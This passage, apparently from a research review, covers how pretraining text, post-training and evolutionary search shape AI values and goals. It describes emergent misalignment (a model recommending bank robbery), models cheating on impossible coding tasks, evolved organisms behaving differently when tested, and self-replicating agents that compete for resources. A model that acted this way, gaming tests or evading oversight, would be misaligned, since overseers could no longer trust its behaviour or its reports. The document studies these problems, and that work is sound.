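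Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and worked nearly as well on questions the documents hadn't covered. Removing text about AI helped much less. Adding synthetic text only at the end of training (the "very end" rows) changed the base models' answers more than including it throughout, even though those models saw only 500 million tokens of it, about a tenth as much.

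Choosing at random would give 50%, though, so the 45% may not show that the model trained on the ordinary web has much of a preference for treachery, or much of a preference at all. The same applies to the 51%. The 74% is the clearest evidence that bad examples teach bad conduct, and to get it the researchers had to train the model on half a billion tokens about misbehaving AIs just before the test.

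The 21% is the strangest result, because the model that had read about misaligned AIs from the start behaved better after post-training than the model trained on the ordinary web. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training has an easier target when the model already represents bad behaviour clearly. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and a developer who had forecast the final score from the training data would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Changing the pretraining data has a strong effect, but this result suggests that it doesn't give developers precise control.

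Its precision is hard to measure because the researchers did only one training run for each data mix. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which was too long for them to repeat with different random seeds. They cite other work in which language-model training varied little between seeds. Their error estimates cover variation between wordings of the questions, not variation between runs.

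The documents also had to resemble the test to have much effect. Mixing in several hundred million tokens of fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, did far less than the scenario documents. Scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly moved either. So the experiment shows that developers can use pretraining text to change how a model answers questions about AI misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence that they can give a model a good character in general, and models this small can't carry out the long, tool-using tasks where character would matter most.

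### When the text arrives and how long the effect lasts

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to instill something closer to character. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant they wanted, and had a language model write short comments in that assistant's voice. They inserted these comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. For example, a web page explaining a fraud might be interrupted by a first-person comment on the harm the fraud would do and the principle it violates. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only alongside harmful text.

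The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with these comments in the training data from the beginning, only in midtraining, at both times or not at all. The early and late versions were trained on the same tokens in a different order, which makes this a cleaner test of timing than the one by Tice and colleagues. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations whose answers matched the constitution.

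The timing of the comments made a large difference on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them to keep the drug available. The model with early comments did 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice than the model that got them in midtraining, and 18 points better than a model that never saw any, so the midtraining comments did not help on this measure. The models with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

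This seems to contradict *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late in training worked very well. The tests may explain the difference. Their documents describe nearly the same situations as the test questions, so the questions are easy for a model that has just read thousands of those documents. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers), a task close to their training examples. Late text may be enough for behaviour that resembles the text, while broader values may need to be taught from early in training. Late documents also worked on the textbook questions, which is some evidence against this, though those questions had the same format as the other questions and concerned the same kinds of risk.

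The early advantage is also a fairly new and fragile result. It was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with scale, but they tested only two sizes, with one run of each version. The advantage also depended on post-training. Most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary answers instead of answers in the constitution's voice. The model had learned the character in pretraining, but the assistant didn't adopt it unless post-training elicited it.

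Pretraining alone did have some lasting effect. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then counted how often the finished assistant still cited it. The model with early comments did so at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did, because nothing in its training data mentioned the article.

To see whether the values lasted, they trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early comments stayed ahead. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, with the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rising from about 2% to 20–60%. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage. Language models that train on tasks they write themselves can lose their refusals in much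 the same way.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less persistent effect. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary post-training mostly ignores it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, an existing 8-billion-parameter chat model, on roughly 3,000 synthetic reports and policy papers, many of which linked AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A judge model graded the replies to 26 new questions on criteria such as whether the trained model noticed harm to animals and offered a gentler alternative. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

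After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. None of the training examples contained arguments against kindness to animals.

The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the initial comparison was uneven, but this makes the later loss more striking. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the conflict with *Alignment Pretraining* and suggest that the order of training may explain it, because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The amount of added data may also matter. Even the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used was about a hundred times larger, although their post-training was also far longer. Encouragingly, compassion spread to humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and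 this effect survived the further tuning.

### The base model's influence on the reward

Developers who rely on reward instead of data may still rely on the data indirectly. A reward model is a network that scores a chat model's answers by how much people would like them, and post-training pushes the chat model toward high scores. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original language model remains in the reward model.

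Researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. Models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists group as agency, while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship, or communion. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40–0.43 standard deviations. When one developer had trained both kinds of model on the same human preferences, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

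The pretrained models that the reward models were built on showed the same split. To see how long the split lasts during training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, changing only the base model. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped closing about a third of the way through training on 77,000 preferences. With another dataset, it took around 100,000 preferences to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but that many didn't close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, perhaps because their method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

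The formula for this kind of post-training shows why it matters. In the ideal case, the finished model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,r(x,y)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before post-training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Pretraining obviously affects $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If the reward comes from a language model, pretraining affects $r$ too, and a developer who raises $\beta$ to overcome the base model's habits may bring some of them back through the reward.

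Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their training text, so the study can't show that the text caused the split, and a preference for the word "Freedom" is weak evidence of how a model will act. But the result is still relevant to systems that supposedly need no human data. If a language model scores the learner's attempts, human text can influence the learner through those scores even when nobody writes an example or a rating, whereas AlphaZero's reward comes only from the rules of the game.

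### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for why stories about AIs would change an AI's behaviour, which they credit to many earlier writers. To predict text well, a network has to predict people. For example, continuing a story in which David is asked to recommend a friend for a job he wants himself requires some representation of what David wants and how honest he is. Pretraining therefore produces a network that can simulate a great many characters, or personas, both real and fictional. Post-training selects one of them as the Assistant and refines it.

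A strict version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a character and the developers train the model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in one program in a thousand, and a malicious one in every second program. A single insecure training example therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 500, to about 5 to 1. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written it and the odds would not change. Real networks change much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is too strong, but experiments show the same pattern. Training on insecure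 code can make a model broadly malicious, and adding a request for insecure code to the same examples prevents this.

Other evidence comes from odd behaviour that nobody would have trained for. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories about runaway AI. Many of the network activity patterns that represent sarcasm or secrecy in fictional characters also represent them in the Assistant. However, post-training may not hold models firmly to the chosen character. *The Assistant Axis* describes models as only loosely tethered to the region of "persona space" that post-training steers them toward.

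Marks and colleagues conclude from the theory that a learner that has never read human text must get any goal-directed behaviour from a source other than the characters in that text. A network that learns Go only from its own games, for example, has no characters to choose from. They don't claim that its goals would be bad, and AlphaZero does play to win, as its designers wanted. But several of the tools described here would not work on such a network, because they depend on characters learned from human text. Documents about admirable AIs change which characters are available, and rewording a request changes what an answer implies about the character who gave it. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of deceit rely on having seen how it represents deceitful people.

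If training on insecure code makes a language model malicious because malicious programmers appear in its pretraining text, then a network trained without such text shouldn't generalize that way. It might just write insecure code. But it would still generalize somehow, and developers would lose their best guide to predicting how, their knowledge of people. Nobody has tested this by comparing a learner that has read human text with an equally capable one that hasn't.

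Systems that start from human text and then train themselves for a long time are a harder case. Marks and colleagues think that very large amounts of post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, especially if the tasks are unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and in their experience the theory didn't become a worse guide to behaviour. All three worked at Anthropic, which gives them a close view of such models, but this last claim is based on their impression rather than a measurement.

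### Small datasets with broad effects

A small amount of bad data after pretraining can override what the pretraining data contributed. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

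The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward contains no description of a villain, and Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the villain was already in the model and easy to find. They also found an internal feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined and that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made normal models misbehave, and turning it down made misaligned ones behave better. This is probably the best direct evidence for the persona selection model.

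Tice and colleagues tested whether better pretraining data could protect a model and found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. Recovery, however, seemed easy in experiments by Wang and colleagues, where about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are less sure about such recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned even when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

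Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment as a whole is less robust than claimed. Their results support this conclusion more strongly for recovery than for the misalignment itself, which they reproduced. They studied one model and mostly one dataset, and a length difference between safe and risky answers can't explain why a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggests robbing a bank. But the length difference is a good reason to distrust any experiment in which the good and bad data differ in some way besides being good or bad.

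These results also show limits to what developers can achieve by screening data. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a screener is more likely to miss it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A filter can remove text that is harmful to read, but the effect of training on the text that remains may not be visible in any one document.

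### Whether post-training is the stronger lever

Post-training certainly can move a model's opinions a long way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained base models on answers from both groups in eleven different proportions. They measured the result by

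$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the answers that match each group's majority view. Supervised fine-tuning produced versions of one Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The models tended to exaggerate the mix, so that a modest majority in the data became a larger one in the answers.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mix, also undid the effect, bringing all eleven versions back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they had started, and after some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mix could restore the balance. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has a weaker effect because it relies on differences in reward among the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces few such differences.

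*Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that preference training with the usual datasets hardly changes them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers whose values differed widely, preference training did change the model's values.

Most of these results come from questions that the training covered in other words, where control looks strong and precise, unlike control through pretraining data. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the models' answers to survey questions that the training hadn't covered shifted less, and making the mix more lopsided than about 70 to 30 shifted them no further. This smaller effect on new questions is more relevant to a system's goals.

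Reinforcement learning can do better at this than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still cheated less on impossible programming tasks, with its score for avoiding such cheating rising from 0.136 to 0.400.

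The scores from *Alignment Pretraining* allow a rough comparison of the effects of pretraining data and post-training. Before post-training, the six models in the table above gave misaligned answers to between 1% and 74% of the article questions, depending on their pretraining data. After identical post-training, the range was 9% to 43%. Post-training therefore removed more than half of the spread, even though its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with AIs that deceive their developers.

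Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, a public model of similar size that wasn't trained on their documents. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo-2 gave misaligned answers 8% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained throughout on documents about aligned AIs. Without that instruction, the rates were 17% for OLMo-2 and 13% for the other model. This isn't a controlled comparison, because OLMo-2 had different pretraining data and post-training, but it suggests that a developer can get similar results without special pretraining text.

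*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that 106 models' answers to value surveys cluster far more tightly than people's, and attributes this similarity to alignment practice. That may be correct, but the models were also trained on much of the same internet text, and a survey of finished models can't separate the two causes.

For behaviour that developers can name and test, post-training probably has more effect than pretraining data, and it is much easier to adjust. Pretraining data seems to matter more in situations nobody thought to cover. In the dilemmas used by Minder and colleagues, for example, raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% made little difference. The effects of post-training also depend on pretraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from human writing what honesty looks like in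 medicine, law and engineering. If the persona selection model is right, this background is why a small reward for honesty about health could also reduce cheating in code, and a learner without it might need a separate reward for each.

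## What evolves in artificial life when only survival is rewarded

When a language model that trains itself misbehaves, its developers can't easily tell whether the cause was the human text it started with or the training that followed. Artificial-life programs, by contrast, aren't trained on human text. In the simplest worlds nobody scores what the programs do either, so their behaviour can come only from the rules of the world and the other programs in it.

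### How parasites arose in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one self-copying program. Each program has its own simulated processor, and a process called the reaper starts deleting programs once memory is about 80% full. Copying errors flip roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so variants keep appearing.

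Two of Ray's design decisions mattered a lot later. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he invented a more forgiving language. Its programs jump to the nearest stretch of code that fits a short pattern instead of to a numbered address. He also let programs read and run code anywhere in memory but write only to their own.

To copy itself, the 80-instruction ancestor searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end. It subtracts one position from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory and calls a copying routine, which has a pattern of its own. The end pattern is 1110 and the routine's pattern is 1100, so a single flipped bit can turn the second into the first. A program with that mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, because its search for the end stops at the copying routine, and it copies only those 45. The offspring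 has no copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But if a full-length program lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring finds that program's routine and uses it to copy itself.

Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took his laptop well under an hour. They didn't damage their hosts directly, but they were better at competing for memory.

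Some hosts then evolved immunity. According to an account published by Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival, an immune host measures its own size and position again before each copy instead of keeping a record of them, so a parasite running the host's code loses its own record. The extra measuring uses more of the host's processor time. In some runs, parasites got around the defence by measuring themselves again too.

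Other hosts became hyper-parasites. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control. It replaced the parasite's record of its own position and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were close relatives, and some of their descendants could copy themselves only in groups. Cheaters then invaded these groups.

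Ray had built nothing into the ancestor beyond copying, and he told the Messenger that he "had no idea" all these types would appear. But he had made this kind of parasitism possible by letting programs run one another's code, and he recognised that the instruction set and operating system determine which relationships can exist. He could also predict the effects of some settings. Giving every program equal processor time favours short programs, giving time in proportion to length favours neither short nor long ones, and increasing time more steeply than length favours long ones. According to the Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray could therefore use the allocation of processor time to influence program size, but it gave him no way to predict whether the small programs would be parasites.

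None of these programs has a goal in any rich sense. A 45-instruction parasite placed alone in memory just fails to copy itself. Tierra shows how varied strategies can become when only survival is rewarded, but it can't show what goals a learning agent would develop.

Avida, another world of self-copying programs, adds a reward by giving more running time to programs that carry out certain computations. A researcher can therefore encourage particular abilities without dictating how a program achieves them. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, point out that Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program written by hand. They wanted to see whether self-copying would arise without one.

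### Self-copying programs from random code

The researchers, most of them at Google, filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The language, which they called BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another. In each epoch, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program of 128 bytes, cuts it in half again and returns both halves to the soup. Nothing is born or deleted, so a program can spread only by overwriting others. If a program $S$ copies itself over any partner $F$, the result is

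$$S+F\longrightarrow S+S.$$

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how much of the soup's structure comes from relations between bytes:

$$\text{high-order entropy}=H-\frac{K}{n}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the individual bytes, $n$ is the number of bytes, and $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, approximated with a compression program. Random bytes don't compress, so the two terms nearly cancel. When the soup fills with copies, it compresses very well and the measure jumps.

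They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

| Starting soup | Conditions | Length | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Some background mutation | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random | No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random | Some background mutation | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random plus one hand-written self-copier | Some background mutation | 128 epochs | 22% |

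Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the short runs to test whether self-copiers were there from the start. A planted self-copier took over about a fifth of the time, while only 0.3% of the random soups had a takeover, which suggests that at most one or two in a hundred already contained a self-copier. Takeovers were just as common without mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

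A later Google study with two of the same authors, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakens that conclusion. It tests whether an individual program copies itself by running it next to random bytes, running the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations, then checking how much of the original is left. This separates the first appearance of a self-copier from its takeover of the soup. In the soup, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing programs at random took 29 million when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. It took 94,000 when the value 64, which helps a program start copying in the right place, was also common.

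Blind sampling from the right mixture was therefore about 50 times faster than the soup. The paper gives a figure of 25, apparently because it compares the number of programs sampled with the number of interactions in the soup, and each interaction changes two programs. A self-copier still can't take over unless it interacts with other programs.

For a designer, the size of these differences is more interesting than the dispute about origins. Changing only the mixture of bytes cut the search from 29 million programs to 94,000, a factor of about 300. The language matters even more. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copiers arise in billions of executions, although one they wrote by hand spread quickly.

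*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that nothing in the soup can change the interpreter, the program that gives each byte its meaning. Nils Barricelli, a mathematician and pioneer of artificial life, worked with systems whose rules of interaction were less separate from the things interacting.

So people strongly influenced whether self-copying began, even though they stated no goal. Once programs start copying themselves, selection favors persistence even if the designer specifies no reward, because the copies become common and, in a soup of fixed size, displace whatever was there before.

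### Evolved programs that met the measure and defeated its purpose

Programs in Tierra had no scoring rule to exploit, because Ray wasn't selecting for any particular result. Researchers who want a useful product usually write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and the computer breeds from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can go wrong with this approach.

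In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walked. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored the height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced towers that didn't move. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Evolution then produced a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot into the air as it toppled and scored nearly ten times as well as the real jumpers.

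GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted lists. Its repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no items out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate.

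The third case is closer to the problem of testing AI systems. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying digital organisms that could copy themselves faster by performing tasks. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

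Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but this only slowed the organisms' progress. They began to perform the tasks at random. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability $p$. It passes the test if it happens not to perform the task, which has probability $1-p$, and it later benefits in proportion to $p$. Its expected advantage is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

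which is zero for organisms that always or never perform the task and highest at one half. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting organisms there as soon as they outpaced their ancestors.

In Ofria's experiment, deleting the organisms that failed a test was enough to produce organisms that behaved differently during the test. They did this without foresight, unlike the agents Byrnes worries about, which behave well because they foresee what their developers would otherwise do.

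We can't tell from these accounts how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists, received 90 stories and printed 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments produced no story, so one experiment in ten might go wrong, or one in ten thousand. The collection may also leave out the worst cases, because researchers can report only the exploits they noticed, and a subtle one might have been published as a success. Lehman and colleagues think the field's most common kind of surprise is probably selecting for something other than what one intended, but this is an informed opinion about surprises only, not about experiments in general.

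The stories do establish that a search with no understanding and no human text can find loopholes that competent people missed, in systems with little else in common. They also show that researchers could usually close a loophole once they had seen it, though Krcah's second attempt and Ofria's second and third show that one repair may not be enough.

### Whether a second run would turn out the same

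How much a designer can prepare for depends on whether the same outcomes recur when evolution is rerun. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from an earlier point and argued that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't appear again. Biologists can do this on a small scale by freezing a sample of bacteria and later thawing it to evolve again. With digital organisms, researchers can just reload a saved file.

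Such experiments can separate the effects of chance from those of history. If copies of one population stay alike while populations with different pasts diverge, early events matter most, and a designer should intervene early. If even the copies diverge, a designer has to wait and choose among the results. Ecoffet and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020, including laboratory evolution, the long isolation of Australia and traits that evolved more than once, and found no straightforward answer. They knew of only preliminary work on chance and history in digital evolution, none of it done with safety in mind.

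Results from the artificial worlds above are also mixed. In BFF soups with identical settings, 40% of runs had a takeover within 16,000 epochs, so chance strongly affected the timing. In Tierra, parasites appeared in run after run, but immunity to them, and resistance to that immunity, appeared only in some runs.

A more direct test comes from Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. Their method starts with one warrior, evolves a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on:

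$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\ldots,w_{t-1}\})\big].$$

At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5. The score rewards both staying alive and destroying competitors.

Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors. To compare behaviour, they recorded how each evolved champion fared against 317 human-written warriors it had never faced. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied with more of these opponents, and the results of champions from different runs became more alike, although their code did not. The researchers compare this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved independently and by different genetic routes.

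The convergence is weak. It appears only in the average over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The experiment also relied indirectly on human data, because a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors in every run. The model's biases could have caused some of the convergence. The lasting variety in the code is some evidence against this, but the model could have produced the same strategy in many different forms. Repeating the runs with random mutations would help settle the question. Kumar and colleagues say this is possible but would make the search far slower.

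Still, if the starting point matters less as a search goes on, a designer can use a few trial runs to see roughly what a scoring rule leads to, and change the rule before using it for anything important. The choice of opponents also helps. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A became 77% rarer when each new warrior had to beat up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest. But one champion's code would be a poor guide to the next champion's, and a predictable outcome may still be one the designer doesn't want, as with Tierra's parasites.

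### Biological evolution as a precedent

Life on Earth is by far the longest run of open-ended evolution, but it is a single run. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how it would look if somebody had started it to produce a beneficial general intelligence. The rule would have been to survive and reproduce. It includes nothing about intelligence or benefit, yet it produced people. Reason presumably spread because it helped its owners reproduce, but people then used it to question their own desires and invent contraception.

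Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a society organised ruthlessly around reproduction would have eliminated creativity, love and justice as inefficient. They therefore think a designer might want agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them.

Agents that outgrow an incentive could end up with any goals. The human case is reassuring only if there is some reason other evolved minds would move in a direction that people like. Without one, the argument rests on a single example. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one candidate, moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If it's correct, agents that reason well might all arrive at the same moral judgments. But philosophers still dispute it, and an agent could perhaps recognise a moral truth without caring about it.

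The tame foxes, like the dogs that people bred from wolves, show that animals produced by undirected evolution can respond very well to directed selection afterwards. Comparing the foxes with Ofria's organisms suggests that this works when selection tests for the wanted behavior in the conditions where it is wanted. The breeders judged foxes by how they behaved around people, which was also what they wanted from them, while Ofria judged his organisms in one environment and then let them live in another.

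Selective breeding also requires control over which individuals reproduce. Breeders have that control over caged animals and can change them a great deal, and a developer who keeps only the best-behaved copies of a model is in a similar position. Selective breeding doesn't help when a population reproduces outside anyone's control, as the cane toads did once they were loose in Australia.

### Selection for usefulness and selection for survival

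Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that present-day language models are not selected for survival. In his account, values began with organisms that had to keep producing their own parts or die. Natural selection gave them internal signals that stand in for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The drive to compete for resources and dominate rivals has the same origin. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and it stops if the electricity fails. Developers and users select models for usefulness, which tends to make them submissive and too eager to please.

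Heylighen also thinks that models learn human values along with human knowledge. Most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so a sentence about killing innocent people is most likely to continue by condemning the killing. He concludes that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, and that the usual stories about AI exterminating humanity are "astronomically implausible".

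That conclusion is much too strong. Human text also contains many villains, and the model that recommended robbing a bank after training on bad car advice seems to have adopted the persona of one. Heylighen also argues that no agent could pursue a goal like eliminating every obstacle, because listing all the obstacles would take more computation than the universe allows. But people seek power without such a list. They use rules of thumb, which he himself describes as how real intelligence copes with a complicated world. An agent trained by reward on long tasks could learn similar rules, including that money and access are generally useful, without evolving a survival instinct.

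He is right, though, that the analogy between evolution and training has limits. A gene spreads or disappears depending on how its carriers fare over whole lives, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters directly, after each batch of examples, toward a target that somebody chose. Developers can also test the result, change the target and start again. Humans evolved without a target to be compared with, so their departure from reproductive success went uncorrected as long as enough of them had children. The human case therefore shows that an agent can pursue something other than what selection favoured, but it gives little evidence of how large the difference will be when developers are checking for it.

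The analogy becomes much closer if agents can reproduce by themselves, and Heylighen ends with this exception to his optimism. If agents copied themselves with variations, selection would favour whichever made the most copies, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Agents that needed electricity to multiply might start competing with people for it, so he advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. The BFF soup is a small example of what worries him, since its programs began as random bytes and some spread by taking space that other programs occupied.

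## Self-play with and without human data: games, teamwork and driving

Self-play uses a reward that people wrote, which Tierra lacked, but no human examples. Several research groups have trained systems on the same task with and without human data, and their experiments come closest to directly testing what that data contributes.

### Winning at Go without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb to program in. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the human games, but the program clearly didn't need them. AlphaZero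 was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero.

Removing the human games changed how well the programs played and which moves they favoured, but they still played to win, because the rules of Go determine the winner and the reward is just that result. An unusual style doesn't put the program at a disadvantage, since it doesn't need its opponent to cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason too. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average against any opponent, so the program needs no information about how people play.

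Even with a fixed reward, agents can develop aims that nobody planned. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers then learned to get over obstacles with ramps. The researchers counted six such phases, each of which forced the other team to adapt.

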